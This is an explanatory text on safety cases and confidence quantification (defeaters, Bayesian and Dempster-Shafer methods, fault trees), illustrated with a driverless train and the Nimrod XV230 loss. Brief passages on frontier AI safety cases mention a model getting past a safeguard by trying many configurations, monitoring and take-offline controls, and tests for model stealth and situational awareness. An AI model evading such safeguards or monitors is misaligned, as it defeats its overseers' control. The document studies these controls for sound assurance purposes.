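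Goodenough and colleagues work through the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. A design review found no ambiguities, and logs from trials showed no user errors. They then ask how each result could mislead. The review might have covered an old design or followed a poor procedure. The logs might be inaccurate, the trials too few, or the users or conditions of use untypical. They treat the doubts about users and conditions of use as open and the other four as eliminated, and write their confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six". This is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true.

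The count is easy to misread when it is used as a score. If engineers had answered five of six doubts about the train's camera and the remaining one was the lack of snow, 5|6 would look better than the keypad's 4|6 while hiding a serious gap. Splitting one easy doubt into three would improve the score further. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues care less about the total than about the list of remaining doubts, which is the useful product of the method because it shows a manager what to investigate next.

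Assurance 2.0 keeps a positive argument that the system is safe and challenges it with defeaters, which are doubts that anyone may attach to any part of the case. Until someone investigates a doubt, the claim it affects and the claims above that one count as unsupported. A refuted doubt stays on file for later reviewers. If the investigation confirms the doubt, the engineers have to change the case, and perhaps the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a small residual risk.

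Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electrician who argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are. The argument has a defeater, which is that each of them may work now but soon fail. This reveals a hidden assumption about time. The electrician can show that the bulb has a long life, but the doubt remains for the switch and the wiring. The top claim therefore needs to state how long the light should work.

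Assurance 2.0 aims for indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess this through logical soundness, probability, challenge by defeaters and the remaining risks. In their work on AI systems, they argue that such confidence requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They therefore recommend guarding the learned component with simpler, better understood systems. The train's lidar detector, which follows a fixed rule, is one such guard.

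### What a failed assumption does to the claims above

Bloomfield and colleagues also give rules for tracing the effect of a problem through a case. Each claim is true, false or unsupported, and each step of the argument is an implication:

(S ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) ⇒ P

P is the parent claim, C₁ to Cₙ are the subclaims beneath it, and S is the side claim that justifies the step. If everything on the left is true, so is P. If anything on the left is false or unsupported, P is unsupported, but it may still be true, because the implication covers only the case where the whole left side is true. Concluding that P is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, rain makes the ground wet, but the ground can also be wet on a dry day because someone used a hose.

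The steps that turn evidence into claims need one more idea, because evidence can count against a claim as well as for it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest asking how much more likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true than if it were false. One way to express this is a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

The result is strongly positive when the evidence favours the claim, near zero when it makes no difference, and strongly negative when it counts against the claim.

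Now suppose the team filmed only in summer. A good result on summer images is about as likely whether or not the detector works in snow, so the measure is close to zero for winter running. The camera claim loses all its support, and so does the top claim, even though the evidence about the lidar and the brake is as good as before. A machine with redundant parts does not necessarily have a redundant safety argument. This train has two detectors, but the argument needs a claim about each of them.

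An argument has redundancy when separate lines of evidence support the same claim. For example, the railway might run the train for a year with a human driver while the camera detector records what it would have reported. If the driver logs every obstacle, comparing the two records supports the camera claim without using the test images. The discovery about summer filming then removes one line of support and leaves the other. Someone still has to judge whether the remaining line is enough on its own. Assurance 2.0 does not automate this judgement, but treats alternative arguments as if the claim needed all of them, so the claim stays unsupported until an engineer revises the case.

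The safety case for a frontier model in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has several branches. One argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and the others rely on controls and safeguards. One open defeater is that a model might get past a safeguard by trying many configurations, without the understanding that the first branch says it lacks. Many of the defeaters would invalidate the safety case if it rested on that branch alone, but they weaken a case that relies mainly on controls less. According to the paper, there are strong reasons to delete the branch. Deleting it would be reasonable, but the safety case would then depend more on every assumption about the controls.

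A failed assumption can also make a claim false. If a deer steps out too close to the train in 1 of every 100 encounters, the train at full speed will fail to stop at least 100 times in 10,000, but the top claim allows only 2. Better detectors can't make the claim true, because the same fact contradicts both the hidden assumption and the claim. The railway would have to lower the speed, fence the line or ask the regulator to accept a weaker claim. With the summer images, however, a successful test in snow could restore the original claim without any change to the train.

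A claim that has lost its support can still be as bad as a refuted one for someone deciding whether to run the train, though. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that "unsupported" has the same effect as "false" if the claim is that the argument establishes safety. A regulator who licenses trains only if their safety case is sound should stop this one in winter, even if the detector turns out to work in snow.

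### Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, was lost on 2 September 2006 when it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The duct dated from about 1969, and two later modifications had added to the danger.

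The aircraft's manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up its safety case between 2001 and 2005. The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. These hazards included the risk of a fire from the hot duct, which the project team later rated "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

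Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, an open hazard would have left the top claim unsupported. The people involved relied instead on the aircraft's record, which was weaker evidence than it looked. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, heavier use from the late 1990s and growing maintenance problems as the fleet aged. Thirty years of flights are good evidence about the next flight only if the aircraft and its use stay much the same, an assumption that no longer held. A hot air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which the inquiry thought should have been a warning.

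The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the military to call them "risk cases", and he wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to have a major part in writing them. None of the Nimrod's operators had helped write its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

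### The confirmation bias objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format itself encourages such failures. She examined safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her objections in a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits a conclusion one already holds. People who have to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so, and reviewers have the same bias. She added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She prefers rules based on experience, and argued in a second message that a required process leaves no room for the bias because applicants do not choose what to report.

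Supporters of safety cases take the objection seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it credible, and Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that a case free of the bias may be impossible to produce. One reply is to rely on independent review. Wilkinson, who helped build the British and Australian offshore regimes, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that both depend on a regulator who rigorously challenges each case. Another reply is to have engineers argue that their system is unsafe, so that any bias helps them find faults. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company did this when it adopted eliminative argumentation.

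The Nimrod case is a warning about the first reply, because its independent adviser did not read the reports. Independence helps only if the reviewer has the time and the authority to reject the work. But Leveson's claim for required processes is too strong as well. Army Technology reports that the Nimrod's hazard analysis had judged an explosion "improbable" in the compartment where the fire began. Hazard analysis is the sort of step a prescribed process would require, and it still left room for a hopeful judgement.

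Asking for defeaters does not remove the bias if the same engineers choose which ones to record, because they may list only the doubts they already know how to answer. Bringing in outsiders is a better safeguard. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues held two workshops at which defence officials and experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters in the group's own templates. But according to *Safety Cases*, very few researchers have tested whether such methods work.

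Language models can now propose defeaters too. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 of them, written for the assurance cases of a car's cruise control and a protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One is that the cruise control relies on a learned sensing system whose inner workings nobody has analysed, so engineers may be unable to predict how it fails. One advantage of using a program is that it has no stake in the car's approval. But this doubt about the sensing system applies to almost every learned component, and engineers would still have to work out which failures to look for.

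## Calculating what one failed assumption does to the top claim

When the railway learns that all its test images date from summer, both the camera claim and the top claim become unsupported under Assurance 2.0. A manager may still want to know how far confidence in the top claim has fallen. Several methods are meant to calculate this from numbers that engineers assign to the parts of the argument, but their results can differ greatly when one part fails.

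### Confidence and failure rate

The train's top claim is a failure rate of at most 2 in every 10,000 encounters. Confidence is the probability that this claim is true. A developer can often increase confidence by raising the failure rate in the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that a weaker claim about a system may deserve more confidence than a stronger one.

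A decision about running the train needs both numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them in one formula:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₀

P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₀ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the railway is 90 per cent confident in its case and thinks that, if the case is wrong, the train might fail to stop in 1 of every 100 encounters. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 12 in 10,000. That is about six times the claimed rate of 2 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the chance that the case is wrong. If the railway then finds a mistake that makes the argument incorrect, P drops to zero and the risk is R₀, which the case was not designed to establish.

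### What failure-free tests support

Some of the numbers in a case come from counting. Suppose engineers run n independent tests, each with the same probability p of failure. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 tests and no failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. The train's brake made 40,000 stops on the rig without failing, so its bound is 0.75 in 10,000, below the limit of 1 in 10,000. Any failure raises the bound. If 1 of the 3,000 tests had failed, the bound would be about 1.6 in 1,000.

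A 95 per cent bound means that a system with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. To get the probability that the claim is true, engineers also need a prior, which is an opinion about the failure rate from before the tests. If they treat every failure rate as equally likely at the start, they end up almost exactly 95 per cent confident, but they should be less confident if they had good reason to expect a poor system. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids relying on a single prior. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, it updates every prior consistent with the available evidence and reports the worst result.

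The 3/n bound holds only if the tests come from the operating domain and each kind of situation is as common in them as in service. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates the reliability of learned classifiers using an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

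How much a failed assumption weakens the top claim depends heavily on the profile. Suppose a detector passed 3,000 tests without a miss, all of them in summer, and 1 encounter in 10 takes place in snow. The tests still support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the summer failure rate, but they provide no bound for snow, where the detector might miss everything. The evidence now supports an overall bound of only 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 1 failure in 10 encounters, which is a hundred times weaker than the original claim.

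Independence is also hard to achieve. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows or overrides a vehicle's planned movement. Consecutive decisions concern the same stretch of road, so Salako and Muhammad describe the decisions as approximately independent at best. They also study logs that record each failure of the monitor but not its type, so a false alarm looks the same as a missed danger. They find that even if an assessor makes cautious assumptions about the missing detail, the conclusions can still be dangerously optimistic.

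### Combining the parts of an argument

Many parts of a case have no failure count, so engineers assign their confidence by judgement. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give each piece of evidence two numbers, one for how likely it is to be right and one for how strongly it would support the claim if it were. When each piece supports the claim separately, they combine them with a formula called noisy-OR:

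P(claim) = 1 − (1 − k) × Πᵢ (1 − xᵢvᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the confidence in the i-th piece of evidence, vᵢ is the strength of its link to the claim, and Π means the terms are multiplied together. The leakage k is the confidence the claim would have without any of this evidence.

In their example, engineers have test results and a mathematical proof that an algorithm is correct. They are 90 per cent confident in the test results, but a finite number of tests can cover only a little of what the algorithm might do, so the link strength is 0.17. The proof would settle the matter if it were right, which gives a link strength of 1.00, but nobody has checked it yet and confidence in it is only 0.50. With zero leakage, confidence in the claim is:

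1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1.00) ≈ 0.58

Making the tests perfect would raise this only to 0.585. If an expert check raised confidence in the proof to 0.90, confidence in the claim would rise to 0.92. This comparison is a sensitivity analysis, and it shows that the team should work on the proof. Under the same formula, confidence in the claim falls to 0.15 if the expert finds a fatal error in the proof, while losing the tests would leave it at 0.50.

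When the claim needs all of its subclaims, Hobbs and colleagues use noisy-AND:

P(claim) = (1 − k) × Πᵢ (1 − (1 − xᵢ)vᵢ)

The leakage is now the doubt that would remain even if every subclaim were certain, and the link strength vᵢ is the share of confidence that the claim loses if subclaim i alone is false. For example, a claim that engineers have dealt with a system's hazards might need two subclaims, that they have found every hazard and that they have mitigated each one. With a leakage of 0.1, link strengths of 1 and 95 per cent confidence in each subclaim, confidence in the claim is 0.81. If the list of hazards is incomplete, it falls to zero, but if the engineers had given that link a strength of 0.6, it would fall to 0.34. The effect of a failed subclaim therefore depends mainly on the link strength that the engineers chose beforehand.

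Software may sometimes set the link strengths. Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate how much work these methods need in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. To keep the work manageable, they suppose that software gives each of n subclaims an equal link strength of 1/n. With four subclaims, each link has a strength of 0.25, so the parent claim would keep three quarters of its confidence after one subclaim failed completely. That default would be badly wrong for any subclaim that is essential to the argument.

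### A bound that needs no independence

Noisy-AND multiplies its terms, which is correct only if the subclaims are independent. There is a simpler bound that holds whatever the relation between them. If pᵢ is the confidence in claim i, its doubt is 1 − pᵢ, and:

P(all the claims are true) ≥ 1 − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Confidence that all the claims hold is at least one minus the sum of the doubts about each claim. If a case needs twenty claims and engineers are 99 per cent confident in each, their confidence that all twenty hold could be as low as 80 per cent. If the claims are independent, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Confidence in all twenty can be at most 99 per cent, and only if the claims would all fail in the same circumstances.

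If confidence in one of the twenty claims drops to 50 per cent, the bound falls to 31 per cent, and the calculation that assumes the claims are independent gives 41 per cent. If it drops to zero, both results are zero, however good the other nineteen claims are. The doubts then add up to more than one, which makes the bound negative, and engineers treat a negative bound as zero. Zero is the correct probability that all twenty claims are true, but it is only a lower limit on the probability that the system is safe, because the system may be safe for a reason that the case does not give.

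Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two calculations for Assurance 2.0 but no longer recommend them for general use. Both give very low confidence for large arguments and take almost no account of how the argument works. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a rule for each step according to how its subclaims are related. The table applies their rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The last column gives the result when confidence in the first subclaim falls to zero.

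| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim | After the first subclaim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, but the parent needs them all | One minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 | 0 |
| Independent, and the parent needs them all | Product of the confidences | 0.61 | 0 |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Product of the conditional confidences | 0.76 | 0 |
| Each covers an equal and separate share of the possibilities | Average | 0.85 | 0.55 |
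| Each supports the parent, for overlapping reasons | Highest single confidence | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Each supports the parent, for independent reasons | One minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 | 0.97 |

(The third row uses confidences of 0.89 in the second subclaim given the first, and 0.95 in the third given the other two.)

The same three subclaims can justify confidence in the top claim of anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on how they are related, and the range is wider after a failure. Judging how they are related therefore matters more than refining the numbers. Averaging the three confidences is the riskiest way to combine them. It makes sense if only one of the conditions will occur and nobody knows which. But a train that will run in summer, snow and fog needs a detector that works in all three, and the probability that all three claims are true can't exceed the confidence in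 the weakest.

### Bayesian networks

All of these rules leave out the chance that the claim is true even though the assumption is false. For a claim C and an assumption A, the full calculation is:

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | ¬A) × (1 − P(A))

Once engineers know that assumption A is false, P(A) is zero and the probability that claim C is true equals P(C | ¬A), but a safety case normally contains evidence only for P(C | A).

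A Bayesian network can do this calculation for many linked statements. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow shows that one statement's probability depends on whether another is true. Every node has a table that gives its probability for each combination of true and false values of the nodes that point to it. When someone learns that one statement is true or false, software recalculates the probabilities of all the others.

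A small Bayesian network for the train's camera needs three nodes: whether the detector meets its limit, whether the test images represent the line, and whether the detector passes the test. Suppose that before the test, the engineers give the detector a 50 per cent chance of meeting its limit and are 90 per cent sure that the images are representative. If the images are representative, a detector that meets its limit passes with probability 0.95, and one that does not passes with probability 0.05. If the images are unrepresentative, either kind passes with probability 0.5. After a pass, the network gives 90.5 per cent confidence that the detector meets its limit. If the engineers then learn that the images are unrepresentative, that confidence falls to 50 per cent.

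The engineers entered that 50 per cent before the test. If they had entered 20 per cent, the network would have returned 20 per cent. The calculation is correct, because a test that can't distinguish good detectors from bad ones should not change the estimate. But after the failure, a manager receives the engineers' original guess, which looks exactly like a result based on evidence.

A network is more useful for finding the assumptions that matter most. Bloomfield and Rushby build one for software tests that rely on an oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is right. Their argument had assumed the oracle was correct. In the network, faulty software passed its tests 33 per cent of the time, largely because the oracle could be wrong. Requiring a specification that is easy to test, which makes a correct oracle more likely, reduced this to 13 per cent. They say they made up the probabilities,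 and think the relationships between the numbers matter more than the values.

Networks can also track an assumption while a system is running. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a network for the learned object detector in a self-parking car. The car measures conditions such as light, rain and fog, and the network uses these measurements to update confidence in the detector. The measurements replace fixed assumptions about operating conditions, but only for the conditions that the network's designers thought to include.

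### Dempster-Shafer theory

A probability of 50 per cent can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, report that people often justify Dempster-Shafer theory on the grounds that ordinary probability does not separate ignorance from chance. The theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a noisy sensor observing a signal light. The assessor can assign some belief to red, some to green, and some to "red or yellow" without dividing it between the two. Belief in red counts only what supports red specifically. The plausibility of red is one minus the belief that the light is some other colour.

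Subjective logic, a related method, gives each claim a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u that add up to one. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, calculate them from r pieces of evidence for the claim and s pieces against it:

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

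W sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, and is usually 2. With 49 observations for a claim and 49 against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. With no observations, belief and disbelief are both zero and uncertainty is 1. A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases.

Herd and colleagues treat an assumption as a condition on a claim. The assessor gives two opinions about the claim, one for when the assumption holds and one for when it fails. For the train's camera, the opinion for snow would be complete uncertainty, with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. This describes an unsupported claim better than a probability of 0 or 0.5 does, but it doesn't help the manager much because it leaves every level of confidence possible. To turn the opinion into a single probability, subjective logic adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief.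 A base rate, often 0.5, sets that share. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability for snow is 0.5, which again comes from a starting value rather than from evidence.

Researchers also disagree about how to combine belief from several sources. Dempster's original rule assumes that the sources are independent, and there are now many alternatives. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that the details remain unsettled, and they do not use the theory. The theory also needs more inputs. For an argument of about 350 nodes, Diemert and Weber estimate 14 hours of work for a Bayesian network and 26 for a Dempster-Shafer method. They assumed 5 minutes to assess each piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how the parts combine, and did not time anyone doing the work.

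### Tests of the published methods

Few researchers have checked whether these methods give trustworthy answers. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published methods in a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced each method's example where they could, then changed the example to see whether the result still made sense. They found a version with an implausible result for nine of the twelve methods.

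One problem was that strong evidence could hide a failure elsewhere. Ayoub and colleagues applied their Dempster-Shafer method to an argument that a system was safe from 21 hazards, and the top claim scored 0.80 for sufficiency. They then discredited the evidence for one hazard, which cut that hazard's score from 0.80 to 0.05. The top claim fell only to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable.

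The result also depended on how the engineers divided the hazards. Graydon and Holloway took the argument with the discredited evidence and described nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard. The machine and the evidence had not changed, but the score dropped from 0.77 to 0.08 and the method now rejected the argument.

A Bayesian network method by Zhao and colleagues was barely sensitive to the failure of an essential assumption. When confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. Another method scored a hazard log partly on whether there was information about the competence of the people who wrote it, so records showing that they were incompetent would meet this criterion.

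Three methods have no counterexample because Graydon and Holloway could not test them. Two gave no example that they could reproduce. The third was an earlier Bayesian method by Hobbs and Lloyd, who had suggested the noisy functions, and its example did not lend itself to a plausible variation.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the methods. Apart from appeals to the underlying mathematics, they found one survey of 21 experts' opinions and one experiment with 31 master's students. In the experiment, the method's answers differed from a student's by about as much as the student's answers varied when the question was repeated. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had also used the students' answers to set the method's parameters. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until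 there is strong, direct evidence that they work. They suggested checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with high calculated confidence later have fewer accidents.

### Replies to the critique

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples arise because the methods use one calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check the logic and resolve the defeaters, so they would notice the discredited evidence at that stage and stop. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side claim that the list of hazards is complete. If the list is almost certainly incomplete, confidence in the top claim is close to zero, as it should be.

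Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how engineers divide up the hazards. Averaging two claims at 95 and 50 per cent gives 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9. They call this example contrived, because a partition should follow natural divisions. Their own weighted average is a better answer, because splitting a claim does not change the average if each part is weighted by its share of the risk. However, the weights are also a matter of judgement, and the result depends on them.

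Checking the logic first is sensible, but the method gives no number for a case with a failed assumption. The engineers have to repair the case instead. Numbers are useful once the logic is sound, either for comparing arguments or for deciding how much less evidence a less critical system needs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that both words and numbers can mislead. Officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. In the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

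Hobbs and colleagues accept that experts cannot supply accurate confidence levels, and that software can turn a few rough guesses into a figure like 73.3662625 per cent. They therefore treat the levels as starting points and look at ratios between results instead of absolute values. In a railway case study, for example, they report that doubting one reviewer's approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by about two thirds.

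In the example of the tests and the proof, the link strength of 0.17 for the tests is a guess, but checking the proof remains a better use of time than perfecting the tests for any value up to about 0.97. Ratios can therefore identify which assumption to check first even if the guess is poor, but they don't reliably measure the damage if that assumption fails. If the proof turns out to be wrong, confidence in the claim falls by 73 per cent when the link strength is 0.17, but by only 30 per cent when it is 0.6.

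Another reply is to use conservative bounds. If the doubts about individual claims are added together, strong evidence for nineteen claims cannot hide the failure of the twentieth. However, the resulting bound on confidence is often too low to be useful. It also tends to be lower for more thorough arguments, because every extra claim with any doubt reduces it, even if the engineers added the claim only to make an existing assumption explicit.

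### A frontier AI example

Barrett and colleagues applied both the sum of doubts and the product to part of a safety case arguing that a frontier model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the case relies partly on a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this claim: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within one day after that.

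For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three subclaims given their evidence, with further doubts about the side claims. Adding up the doubts gave a confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gave about 0.2. To reach a target of 95 per cent, each of seven separate inputs would need a confidence of about 99.3 per cent. They expect this to be very hard to achieve for claims about future events, and the full case has many more parts.

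The low confidence in these results comes from the inputs, not from the pessimistic formulas. When Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example, they found that the product was exactly right for it. Each subclaim assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying the confidences in the subclaims follows the ordinary rule for a sequence of events.

Even here, a subclaim can fail without making the seven-day claim false. If monitoring takes two days instead of one, the developer can still meet the deadline by updating the safety case in four days. The formula gives zero because it depends only on whether each step met its own limit. A better model would add up the times, which could show how much delay in one step the others can make up for.

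Barrett and colleagues tried estimating probabilities for the individual claims with a version of the Delphi method that uses language models instead of a panel of experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily accurate. They found numerical confidence difficult to establish, but thought the attempt improved the safety case. They also suggest using the numbers to decide which defeaters to investigate first, taking into account how much confidence is at stake, how likely the doubt is to be confirmed and how much work it would take to check.

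Later work assesses how strongly each piece of evidence favours its claim instead of giving an overall percentage. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports that Barrett and colleagues did this for Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities. The test results only weakly confirmed the stronger claims, that the model lacks the stealth of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation in deployment. A developer can respond by designing more discriminating tests, without accepting any particular percentage for the top claim.

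## Fault trees for systems with learned parts

Unlike a confidence calculation, which starts from the argument about a machine, a fault tree starts from the machine and traces a system failure down to the combinations of smaller failures that can cause it. H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the method in 1961 to analyse a missile launch control system. When an assumption about a learned component proves false, a fault tree can often show how much more frequently the whole system will fail.

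### Gates, basic events and cut sets

The top event of a fault tree is the system failure that engineers want to prevent. The analysis typically begins with a known hazard and works down to its causes (McDermid, Jia and Habli, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). For the driverless train, the top event is that the train fails to stop short of an obstacle.

Logic gates connect the top event to its causes. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if at least one of the events below it occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. At the bottom are the basic events, which the engineers do not divide any further. The train's tree has three:

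Train fails to stop = (camera misses the obstacle AND lidar misses it) OR brake fails

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of its events means it no longer causes the top event. The train has two minimal cut sets. One contains the camera miss and the lidar miss, and the other contains only the brake failure. A cut set with a single event is a single point of failure, which safety engineers try to design out. The train has only one brake, so that brake has to be far more reliable than either detector.

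The fault tree shows how the train can fail to stop, while the safety case gives the reasons to believe that such failures will be rare. In the tree, either detector is enough to prevent a collision, but the safety case needs a claim about each of them. The tree also contains no evidence, so its result is the same whether a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from thousands of tests or from a guess. Engineers therefore use a fault tree inside a safety case, to justify the step from claims about the parts to a claim about the whole.

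### The train in clear weather and in snow

Suppose the railway has replaced both detectors and the brake with better ones. The camera and the lidar now each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the brake fails in 1 stop in 10 million. If C, L and B are the probabilities of the three basic events, and the events are independent, then:

P(top event) = 1 − (1 − C × L)(1 − B)

The result is about 0.001 × 0.001 + 0.0000001, or 1.1 in a million. The two detectors account for about 91 per cent of it and the brake for the rest.

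The railway could hardly establish such a low rate by testing the whole train. Under the 3/n rule, a 95 per cent bound of 1.1 in a million takes about 2.7 million encounters without a failure, while a bound of 1 in 1,000 on a single detector takes only 3,000. Engineers can use the tree to calculate a rate they can't test from rates they can, which is the method's main attraction and also why so much depends on the two detectors being independent. Testing the brake's rate would take 30 million stops without a failure, so that rate would have to come from an analysis of the brake's own parts.

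Birnbaum importance, named after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, measures how much each basic event matters:

I(event) = P(top event | the event occurs) − P(top event | the event does not occur)

For the camera this is L × (1 − B), or about 0.001, because a camera miss causes a collision only if the lidar misses the obstacle too. For the brake it is 1 − C × L, or almost 1.

| Basic event | Minimal cut set | Probability in clear weather | Importance in clear weather | Probability in snow | Importance in snow |
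|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the obstacle | Camera and lidar | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |
| Lidar misses the obstacle | Camera and lidar | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Brake fails | Brake alone | 1 in 10 million | Almost 1 | 1 in 10 million | Almost 1 |
| Top event | | 1.1 in a million | | 1 in 10,000 | |

The snow columns show what happens when the assumption about the camera fails. All its images came from summer, and in snow it misses 1 obstacle in 10, which raises its miss rate by 0.099. Multiplying this increase by the camera's importance gives the rise in the probability of the top event, 0.000099. That probability increases about ninetyfold, from 1.1 in a million to 1 in 10,000.

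The camera caused the increase, even though the brake's Birnbaum importance is about a thousand times as high. Birnbaum importance measures the effect of a change in a component's failure probability, but not how likely that change is. A brake on a test rig is unlikely to become a thousand times less reliable overnight, but a learned detector can become a hundred times less reliable when the weather changes. The lidar's importance has also risen from 0.001 to 0.1, so an error in its miss rate now has a hundred times as much effect on the top event's probability. The engineers should next check how well the lidar works in snow.

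The railway's top claim allows 2 failures in 10,000 encounters. In snow the train fails in 1 in 10,000, so it still meets the top claim, even though the claim that the camera misses at most 1 obstacle in 100 is false. With the lidar and brake unchanged, the camera could miss almost 1 obstacle in 5 before the top claim became false. Assurance 2.0 would class the top claim as unsupported in all these cases, which is correct for the argument as written, but the engineers can use the numbers from the tree to make a new argument.

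If the engineers don't know how often the camera misses obstacles in snow, they can assume that it misses all of them. The probability of the top event then becomes about L + B, or 1 in 1,000. This is five times the limit, so the train should not run at full speed in snow until they know more. This bound depends on the lidar's miss rate but requires no guess about the camera's. By contrast, the Bayesian network for the train's camera could only return the confidence that the engineers had entered before the test.

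A bound of this kind is especially useful if the second detector comes with a mathematical guarantee. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design for self-driving cars that pairs a learned detector with a lidar detector that engineers can verify. The lidar detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee implies a maximum speed, below which the car avoids a collision even if the learned detector misses the obstacle. The safety claim then depends on the height of the obstacle and no longer on what the network has learned. A low branch far ahead, for example, may not satisfy the inequality.

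An average failure rate can hide a failed assumption. If 1 encounter in 10 takes place in snow, the train's overall failure rate is about 11 in a million, which looks acceptable. But a manager deciding whether to run the train on a snowy night needs the rate for snow, which is about nine times higher.

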